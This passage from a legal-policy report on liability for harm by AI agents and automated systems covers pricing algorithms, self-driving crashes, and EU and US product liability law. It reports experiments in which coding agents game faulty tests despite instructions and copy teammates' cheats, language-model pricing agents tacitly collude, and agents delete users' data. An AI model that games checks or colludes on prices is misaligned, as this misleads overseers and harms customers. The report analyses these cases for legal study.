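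Sharing a software supplier is not enough by itself to make competitors liable. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), guests sued Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels were free to reject its recommendations, and the guests did not claim on appeal that it passed confidential information between hotels. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the guests, holding that the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels.

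The soap shops' customers have a weaker case than these guests because the shops do not share a supplier. *Gibson* suggests that renting agents that run on the same model would not by itself make the shops liable.

California and New York have passed laws on pricing software since these lawsuits began. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using one as part of a conspiracy, and prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing others into adopting its prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to begin, because claimants no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. The soap customers would still lose, because each shop has its own program, nobody coerced anyone, and claimants must still prove a conspiracy.

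New York's law, in force since December 2025, goes further but covers only residential rents. It applies to software that collects information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such recommendations counts as having made an unlawful agreement, even without ever contacting another landlord. Plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove that landlords agreed with each other, the hardest thing to prove in the RealPage cases.

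It is less clear whether the New York law would cover a landlord whose own AI agent reads rivals' advertised rents and suggests a rent. The agent arguably collects, analyses and recommends, but the legislature was thinking of shared services, and a court might not want to treat every landlord who uses software to check the market as a conspirator. A program that learned only from the landlord's own vacancies would fall outside the law, even if it learned to keep rents high.

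### Banning the algorithm

Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a more direct solution in 2018, which was to prohibit certain pricing algorithms. A company could then be liable for using one even if it had made no agreement with anyone. The main targets would be programs that reward a rival for high prices and punish it for low ones. As Clark and Ershov explain, authorities look for communication between human managers because they cannot see the pricing rules in the managers' heads. But authorities can examine a program, and could test it in simulated markets before anyone used it.

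The experiment by Calvano and colleagues shows how such a test might work. An official would force a rival's price down and watch the response. Honest competitors also match price cuts, so the official would need evidence beyond matching. When the forced cut was small, both Q-learning programs dropped below the forced price and later returned to the old high price. A seller only matching its rival would not have gone lower, and one competing for customers would have had little reason to go back up.

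Language models would be much harder to test. They have no pricing rule in code that an official could read, and the results from Bichler and colleagues imply that the same model could pass in one set-up and fail in another. A test for retaliation might also clear a model that had raised prices. In Lee's experiment, Gemini tended to lead prices up, but once a market had settled, it responded to a new price cut only about one time in five.

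Gemini also made the least profit of the three models that colluded, because the others priced a few cents below it and took its customers. A fine based on who raised the price would therefore fall on the seller that profited least, while a fine based on profit would punish sellers for charging slightly less.

The case for a ban also depends on whether such collusion is common outside simulations. Lee thinks there is now substantial evidence that pricing software raises prices in real markets, including patterns among Amazon sellers that are consistent with tacit collusion. But Keppo and colleagues note that companies have only recently begun to use language models for pricing, so there is little public data on this use. A broad ban could stop programs from responding to price cuts, which would harm customers.

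Telling the pricing model not to collude is a smaller measure that might be worth trying first. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini that instruction, prices in most of the markets they tested fell well below the competitive level. In a negligence case, it would be hard to justify leaving out a precaution that takes one sentence. But sellers profit from high prices and have no legal duty to include the instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could check whether sellers had included it.

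### Which agent caused the harm?

The soap customers could at least prove causation, because the high prices depended on both programs. If either shop had charged $1.47 every day, the other could not have profited by staying at $1.92. By contrast, when AI agents copy misconduct from one another, the wrong may be obvious while it remains unclear whose agent caused it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on such copying, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating and required agents to report any task they could not complete. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated by writing code to fool the test. In teams, 94% of those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated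 too.

Suppose one firm's agent cheats, another firm's agent sees this and cheats too, and the second agent's faulty code causes a customer a loss. If the customer sues the first firm, they must show that the second agent would probably not have cheated without the example. One of Vaid's experiments varied the number of accepted cheats that agents saw, which makes a rough calculation possible.

| Model | Cheated after seeing no cheats | Cheated after seeing one | Minimum share of the cheating due to the example |
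|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 90% |

For Luna, 96 agents in 100 cheated after seeing the example, and at most 44 of them would have cheated anyway. The example therefore made the difference for at least 52 of the 96, or 54%. That only just meets the civil standard of more likely than not, and a court would also have to accept that a laboratory rate applies to this agent.

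The calculation fails when there are several bad examples. All of the Luna agents cheated after seeing three cheats, but 96% cheated after seeing only one. If three firms' agents had each set a bad example, each firm could correctly say that an agent that saw all three would almost certainly have cheated after seeing only the other two, even though the three examples together made cheating much more likely.

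The origin of the behaviour may be even harder to find in a large group. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents gave no warnings. In all, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If 256 different firms had run these agents, a victim might have to trace the cheating through several firms that had never heard of each other. A claimant in the Hugging Face intrusion would not have this problem, because OpenAI ran all of the roughly 700 agents that took part.

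Copying may also explain less outside the laboratory than it seems to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that OpenAI's agents probably found their message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

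Courts have relaxed the rules on causation before. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed, many American courts hold each person who started a fire liable. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he was not responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken sue several manufacturers without identifying which one had made it. Each manufacturer could owe damages in proportion to its share of the market.

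The fire rule would help against the three firms that each set a bad example, and *Summers* might help a victim who can name a few possible culprits. But in *Summers*, both hunters were careless. A victim of 256 agents would have to show that each defendant ran its agent carelessly, and some of the firms may have given clear instructions and had no reason to expect trouble. *Sindell* fits even less well. A drug maker's market share is a fair guide to how much harm it caused, but one agent that cheats early and in view of many others may do more damage than a hundred that cheat later.

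A victim may do better to sue whoever runs the shared system. In Vaid's experiments, the label "accepted" came from an automatic check that the system's operator could have improved. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When the example stayed visible after an AI reviewer had examined it and, in nearly every case, rejected it, 34% of agents still cheated. An operator who knew this and left the examples in place would have trouble showing it took reasonable care. The victim would then need to prove only that better checks would probably have prevented the loss, not which agent cheated first.

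## Self-driving cars: the prosecution of a safety driver and Britain's statute

After a crash involving a self-driving car, it is usually clear which machine caused the harm, but people dispute whether the person in the driver's seat or the company behind the software should be held responsible. Arizona prosecutors, a Florida jury and the British Parliament have each answered differently.

### The crash in Tempe

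On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

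| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Unknown object or vehicle, changing several times | Predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | The same |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Could no longer steer round her; held back braking for one second |
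| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system was also designed not to brake hard when doing so could reduce the impact of a collision but not prevent it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

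Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the Uber system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Six seconds before the impact, she looked down again for five seconds. Her video service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

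An attentive driver could probably have stopped. At about 44 mph, and with the braking the police thought possible on that road, the car needed roughly 22 metres to stop. Allowing 1.5 seconds to react adds 30 metres. To stop in time, Vasquez had to notice Herzberg about 2.6 seconds before the impact, and she had a clear line of sight for at least 5.6 seconds.

### Why only the driver faced charges

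The local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County attorney. In a letter to her Maricopa counterpart, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons.

The decision may have been made because it is usually hard to attribute a crime to a company. Arizona generally convicts a company of a serious crime only if its senior managers took part in the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. Uber had banned phones and trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers, which would have helped its defence. But by February 2018 it had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban, and it rarely checked the cameras pointed at drivers. In autumn 2017 it also removed the second employee from each car, which let it run more cars. A prosecutor could have argued that managers knew drivers were looking at phones and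 made the danger worse.

Polk returned the file to Maricopa County, whose prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The plea therefore established that Vasquez had created a danger, but no jury decided whether she was criminally responsible for the death.

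A jury also never decided what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone, on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. It named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

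### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame and protect the technology's reputation. The term applies when people blame the nearest human for a failure that person had limited control over. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early news coverage blamed the operators, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, and a substitute reading misled them.

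This description fits Vasquez badly. She could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen and braked to a stop. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report and the plea, when it was less clear what Vasquez had been doing.

The concept better explains how Uber was treated. Elish cites research showing that people pay less attention as automation does more of the work, and that they are poor at taking over suddenly. Vasquez had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. Uber could have predicted this distraction and had cameras it could have used to check for it. Vasquez deserved blame, but that does not excuse the people who designed a test that depended on one bored person staying alert.

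AI agents could create much clearer cases. Suppose Alder requires an employee to approve every deletion, and the agent sends her 400 requests a day. After a month of harmless requests, she approves the deletion of Birch's folder without opening it. She could have stopped the deletion, but she could not realistically have checked every request properly. Birch's lawyers should ask who designed the approval process before they argue that she was careless.

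### Dividing the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

American juries can blame both the driver and the manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for his phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). He was using Autopilot, which helps steer and control speed but needs an attentive driver. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

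According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge let the jury consider two design-defect complaints against Tesla: drivers could use Autopilot on roads it could not handle, and it did too little to make them pay attention. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months, including once on that drive. He could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive.

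In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensatory damages as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which implies a total loss of about $129 million.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tesla's 33% of the loss | $42.6m |
| McGee's 67% of the loss | about $86.5m |
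| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200m |
| Tesla's total | $242.6m |

Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so the victims cannot collect McGee's share from Tesla. McGee had already settled with them for an undisclosed sum. If that sum was small, Tesla's compensatory damages alone would leave most of the loss unpaid.

Tesla has appealed. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), several business groups argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They note that McGee was pressing the accelerator, and warn that manufacturers will offer fewer safety features if each one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. This is a reasonable objection to demanding cameras or braking systems that were rare at the time, but it is weaker against the lockout, which Tesla could have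 made last longer without inventing anything. One of the victims' experts testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, though Tesla called that testimony speculative.

The punitive damages are easier to challenge. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury blamed the driver most. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three states want the court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive award to about $128 million, three times the compensatory damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

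### Britain's answer

Benavides's family waited more than six years for a verdict that an appeal court may yet overturn. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 aims to pay victims before anyone settles who was at fault. It works as follows:

1. An insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself.
2. Its insurer compensates anyone who suffers injury or property damage, including the person in the driver's seat. Nobody has to prove carelessness or a defect.
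3. The insurer may pay less if the victim was partly at fault, as a pedestrian who crossed carelessly might be.
4. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

In step 4, the insurer still has to prove negligence or a defect. If every company was careful and nothing was defective, the insurer bears the loss and spreads it across its customers' premiums. Matthias's gap would remain, since nobody was to blame, but the victim would still receive compensation.

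The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with safety approval and driving offences. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The Act requires a level of safety at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

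While the car drives itself, a person in a position to take the controls is the user-in-charge. She is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She must still make sure the car is insured and roadworthy. If the car asks her to take over, she has a set period to do so, after which she loses the immunity. If a journey has no user-in-charge, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee it.

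The Act does not make the authorised entity guilty of dangerous driving in the user's place, so a fatal crash could end with no conviction, even if the car drove in a way that would have sent a human driver to prison. Regulators can fine the entity, order it to fix a problem or withdraw its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it hides or misstates important safety information. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, overstates the change when it describes the manufacturer or developer as directly liable for driving offences.

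The immunity would not have protected Vasquez. Uber's system relied on her to watch the road and brake in an emergency, so it could not have qualified as self-driving under the Act. The Act would help someone in her position because a company could not get such a car authorised and then tell its buyers they could stop watching the road.

Very little of this has been tested in practice. The insurance rules came into force in April 2021, but Britain still had no self-driving cars in use four years later, according to the Interface brief. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and implement the full 2024 Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no user-in-charge has the immunity yet.

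### A scale of autonomy for AI agents

Smakman, Soder and colleagues want courts and lawmakers to apply the British idea to AI agents, so that liability moves from user to developer as the user loses control. They propose five levels, based on how broad an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and websites it can reach. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user bears most of the liability. At level 5, it chooses and carries out tasks with little human involvement, and the developer bears more. Their brief is inconsistent about level 3, where liability begins to shift to the developer in one passage but stays with the user in another.

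The scale would give developers a reason to build in approval steps, since an agent that asks before spending money would be rated at a lower level. But like the rule on independent contractors, it could reward users for supervising less. Alder could switch off its agent's confirmation prompts in a minute, which would raise the agent's level and shift some of the liability to the vendor.

The brief addresses this problem by saying that users should remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it. But once a court has to ask whether Alder was careless to switch off the prompts, the autonomy level no longer decides who pays. The scale is then useful mainly as a checklist of who could control what, and the brief notes that researchers have no settled way to measure autonomy.

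AI agents also lack much of what makes the British scheme work for cars. Most agents need no licence. A user-in-charge can stop watching the road because the government has approved the car for that purpose, but Alder has only the vendor's word that its agent is safe. A similar immunity would reward Alder for trusting a product that no regulator had checked.

The law also does not generally require anyone to insure an AI agent, so a victim may have no insurer to claim from. Smakman and colleagues suggest special insurance schemes. A legislature could require businesses to insure the agents they deploy, but insurers would struggle to set premiums without the decades of claims data they have for cars. A law that copied the 2018 Act's wording would also exclude many likely victims, such as the rental firms that lost bookings through PocketOS, because that wording does not cover pure economic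 loss.

The hardest feature of Britain's statute to copy for other AI agents is its focus on one bounded task. Because a self-driving car only drives, Parliament could compare it with a competent driver and specify which offences its user is not liable for. An agent that Alder hires to cut a storage bill might delete files, sign a contract or email a client, and no single human occupation provides a standard for all of these. A narrower agent would be easier to regulate. If an agent only prepared tax returns, a legislature could test it against a competent accountant and require its provider to carry the same insurance as an accountant.

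## The EU's new Product Liability Directive: compensation without proof of fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects in their products, however careful they were. It covers almost every product, including AI agents, whereas Britain's scheme compensates the victims of only one kind of machine.

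The rules apply to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original date of 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the new directive nor the old one from 1985. AI agents already on sale stay under the old rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new. An agent launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if an update gave it an unplanned and dangerous ability, such as deleting files.

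### Software as a product

Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the old directive (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the vendor's servers. Information is not a product, so someone who follows bad advice in an e-book has no claim. It is unclear whether bad advice from a chatbot is information or a fault in the software. An agent that deletes files is a much clearer case, because the harm comes from running the program.

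The directive exempts free open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a free AI agent this way is therefore not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the volunteer's code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose a family asks an AI agent to remove duplicate photographs, and it deletes their whole collection. (Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) gives a similar example, an app that empties a photo library.) Under the directive, a vendor's warning that AI makes mistakes is not enough to make an unsafe product safe. Makers must also allow for predictable misuse, including by users who aren't concentrating.

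Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's view that a maker loses responsibility for a machine that learns. But recitals only guide interpretation, and the article itself lists learning as one circumstance among many, so the family must still show that the agent was less safe than people could expect.

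### Whom the family can sue

The family can sue the vendor that put its name on the agent, even if another company wrote the software. They can also sue the developer of the AI model inside the agent if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If both companies are liable, the family can collect the full amount from either. A third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what the companies owe, though the family's own carelessness may. A contract term like Anysphere's cap on damages has no effect on such a claim.

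The victim doesn't have to be a customer. If Alder's agent had deleted an employee's holiday pictures from a shared folder, she could sue the vendor and the developer under the directive. She couldn't sue Alder under the directive merely for using the agent, but she could still sue Alder for negligence.

Many AI companies are based outside the EU. If the family had bought a toaster made in China, it could also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if neither existed in the EU, the company that stored and shipped the toaster. A family that buys software directly from an American website may find no such company. An online marketplace is liable only if it gave the impression that it supplied the product or controlled the supplier, and then failed to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month. The family might therefore win its case at home and then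 have to enforce the judgment in California.

### Proving a defect

The vendor has the logs, and the family probably can't afford an expert to study them. Once the family shows that its claim is plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, calls the disclosure rule a significant change for countries whose courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

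The directive also requires courts to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

An agent that deletes every photograph when told to remove duplicates looks similar to the exploding bottle. If it instead deleted forty blurred pictures that were not duplicates, the vendor could more easily call this an ordinary mistake.

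Courts must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works. This will help most in countries where courts normally demand more certainty than English and American civil courts do. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

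### Defects nobody could have found

A vendor escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available. The vendor's own knowledge doesn't matter. If the vendor can still update the product, the recitals extend this test for as long as the product stays under the vendor's control. For example, such a vendor would struggle to use the defence in April for a flaw that researchers had described in March.

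As with foreseeability in negligence, much depends on how generally a court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this agent would misread this family's folder names, but a vendor can tell by examining its product that it has no way to undo a deletion.

Manufacturers have another defence if the defect probably arose after the sale, as when a garage damages a car's brakes. They can't use it for defects in software, updates or connected services still under their control, or for a failure to supply a necessary safety update. If an update makes an agent dangerous, the vendor can't avoid liability by showing that the agent was safe when the family bought it. The vendor can still argue that nobody could have discovered the danger, because these exceptions don't apply to that defence.

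Member states may remove the defence for undiscoverable defects, within limits. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. An AI vendor might therefore have to compensate people harmed by an undiscoverable defect in Finland but not in Germany.

### The photographs and the firm's records

If the same agent made the same mistake with a firm's customer records, the firm would have no claim under the directive. It compensates only individuals, and it covers lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes.

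| Deleted data | Is the victim a person? | Was the data purely private? | Claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family's photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A freelance photographer's folder of family and client pictures | Yes | No | No |
| A firm's customer records | No | No | No |

The rule for physical property is more generous, excluding only things used exclusively for work. If a defective product burned the photographer's laptop, she could claim for the laptop but not for the mixed folder stored on it. The reason given in the recitals for the stricter data rule is the risk of too many lawsuits.

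The family may not recover much either. They can claim the cost of restoring the photographs, but if they have a free backup, they have lost nothing the directive compensates. Photographs lost for good have a market value close to zero, and compensation for distress depends on national law. Januschewsky notes that the new rules abolish the €500 deductible for property damage, which would have eliminated many claims of this size.

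Pure economic loss does not create a claim under the directive. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The directive would therefore not cover Heyneman's sponsorship bill, PocketOS's lost weekend or the higher prices that pricing software may cause. Shambaugh would need a medically recognised psychological injury, because damage to his reputation doesn't count. The directive clearly covers the kind of damage caused by the fatal car crashes, but not most of the other harm AI agents have caused so far.

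Birch never chose Alder's agent and had no contract with its vendor, so it doesn't fit well with the argument for excluding businesses, which is that business customers can protect themselves. Providers make much the same argument for capping their liability. Much of the work people give AI agents is business work, so although the directive treats software as a product, it excludes many of the losses that these agents are most likely to cause.

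### Which countries have passed the law

A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each country then passes its own law, in this case by 9 December 2026. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

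Germany has since joined the first group. On 8 October, its parliament adopted a law that *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes as the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. Austria had published a draft, but as of 4 December Januschewsky had found no government bill before its parliament.

If Austria is late in implementing the directive, a family there generally can't use it against a private company. They could ask a court to interpret Austria's existing law in line with the directive, or sue the state for the loss its delay caused, but neither option is attractive for a family that has lost some photographs.

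### The companion that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people and companies suing for carelessness rather than for a defect. Which losses they could recover would have depended on national law.

Even if Birch proves that Alder carelessly ignored a legal duty to limit the agent's access, Birch must still show that this carelessness led the agent to delete the archive. Under the proposal, a court would have presumed that link if Alder had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, the breach had probably influenced what the agent did, and the agent's action had caused the loss. For AI systems outside the high-risk categories of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, the court would also have had to find that proving the link was excessively difficult. Courts could have ordered defendants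 to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Axel Voss, the centre-right German who led the European Parliament's work on it, opposed the withdrawal. The argument resumed after the Hugging Face break-in, and in an October 2026 debate Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, spoke with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps the withdrawal had left, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system.

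Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered in the debate that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act is mainly about preventing harm and penalising companies that break the rules, and a fine paid to a regulator would not compensate Birch. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The Product Liability Directive already provides much of that liability for AI. She also wants a liability law that covers testing and development, where the directive has a gap. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service, so an unreleased prototype that escapes from a test would normally not be covered.

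The withdrawn proposal might have helped fewer victims of AI agents than its supporters suggest. At PocketOS, it was clear which command deleted the data, and the difficult question was whether anyone had been careless. The proposal's presumption of causation would have been more useful against a developer, because it is hard to connect a careless decision in training with one bad action months later. It would not have helped a victim if no one had been careless.

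### Is an AI system a product in America?

American courts have often distinguished products from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court reached the same conclusion about an algorithm that New Jersey used to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial.

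In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app continue. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She complained, among other things, that the app didn't check users' ages. The judge allowed her product liability claims only so far as they concerned defects in the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested the ruling. The *Benavides* jury did hold Tesla liable for the design of its driving software, but Tesla sold that software inside a car, which is obviously a product.

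Birch would have a better argument than Shambaugh under the distinction in *Garcia*, because a blog post expresses an idea and deleting an archive does not. American law would also help Birch because it lets companies bring product liability claims for damage to property other than the product itself, although Birch would have to persuade the court that its files were property.

The claimant would then need to prove a defect. Shrestha explains in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* that under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. Some US states instead judge a design by the safety an ordinary consumer would expect, which is closer to the EU's test.

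For an AI agent, the easiest alternatives to prove are changes outside the model. Birch's expert could show that the vendor could have kept deleted files for 30 days, much as Railway already did for deletions on its website. It would be far harder to show that different training would have made the agent leave the archive alone without making it worse at its job. Lawsuits may therefore push vendors to add approval steps and recovery periods sooner than they push developers to build models with better judgment.

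### A defect or an ordinary error?

An AI agent that deletes the wrong folder is choosing which files to delete, as its maker intended, but it has chosen badly. This is more like a human assistant's mistake, which people don't call a defect, than like a toaster catching fire, where the product fails to do what its maker intended.

Shrestha would divide such cases by whether the harm came from human design or only from human influence. "Automated" AI follows instructions that people wrote in advance, like a thermostat that turns on the cooling above 75°F. If it causes harm because a sensor fails to detect something or the instructions were bad, a court can apply ordinary product liability. "Autonomous" AI learns and chooses its own means. In Shrestha's example, a robot in a contest to herd the most robotic sheep put one sheep in its pen, shut the gate and began destroying its competitors.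 Students had given the robot its goal but had not told it to destroy anything.

For these errors of judgment, Shrestha would have courts weigh four factors:

- whether the manufacturer or user could have foreseen the harm;
- what precautions each had taken;
- how long each had controlled and trained the system;
- whether local or industry customs had taught it to accept certain risks.

A court could then hold the manufacturer, the user, both or neither liable.

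The distinction is harder to apply to today's AI agents. PocketOS's agent failed to detect that it was deleting live data and also showed poor judgment by not checking. Developers don't write a rule for each decision, but they choose the training, the tools and the limits, which are both design and influence. How long a user has had the system is also a poor guide to the user's influence when the model no longer learns once deployed, because one careless instruction can affect an agent more than a year of ordinary use.

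Shrestha's test would also give manufacturers a reason to blame the AI, because a manufacturer that persuaded the court that the AI had used its own judgment would escape strict product liability. It would instead face a balancing test under which it might owe nothing. This seems very similar to the autonomy defence that California has barred. The EU's recital on learning products avoids this problem by treating the ability to behave unexpectedly as part of the design.

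Error rates don't settle the matter either, because the directive does not specify whether a court should judge the agent's overall record or the one action that caused the harm. Suppose the photo agent wipes a collection once in 100,000 jobs, while people tidying their own pictures do so once in 20,000. The vendor would say that its product is five times safer than people doing the job themselves, and the family would reply that no sensible person would have deleted everything when asked to remove duplicates.

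A court can often avoid that choice by looking at how the product handled errors its maker knew would happen. If the vendor could cheaply have kept deleted photographs for 30 days, the agent was arguably defective because one bad decision was enough to destroy them, even if that decision was excusable. This approach works less well for irreversible actions, such as sending a confidential email. If an agent makes such a mistake despite every reasonable safeguard, and does so less often than a careful person would, a court may well find no defect. The victim would then get nothing under product liability law, and could recover without proving fault only if the law also stopped requiring a defect.

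## Strict liability for AI developers: Gabriel Weil's proposal and the bills in Congress

If every company involved was careful and its product had no defect, Birch can recover only under the purest form of strict liability. American law already applies this rule to people who keep tigers or blast rock with dynamite. Gabriel Weil, now a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts or legislatures to extend it to the developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Members of Congress have also drafted bills that would make developers liable for what their AI agents do.

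### Tigers, dogs and dynamite

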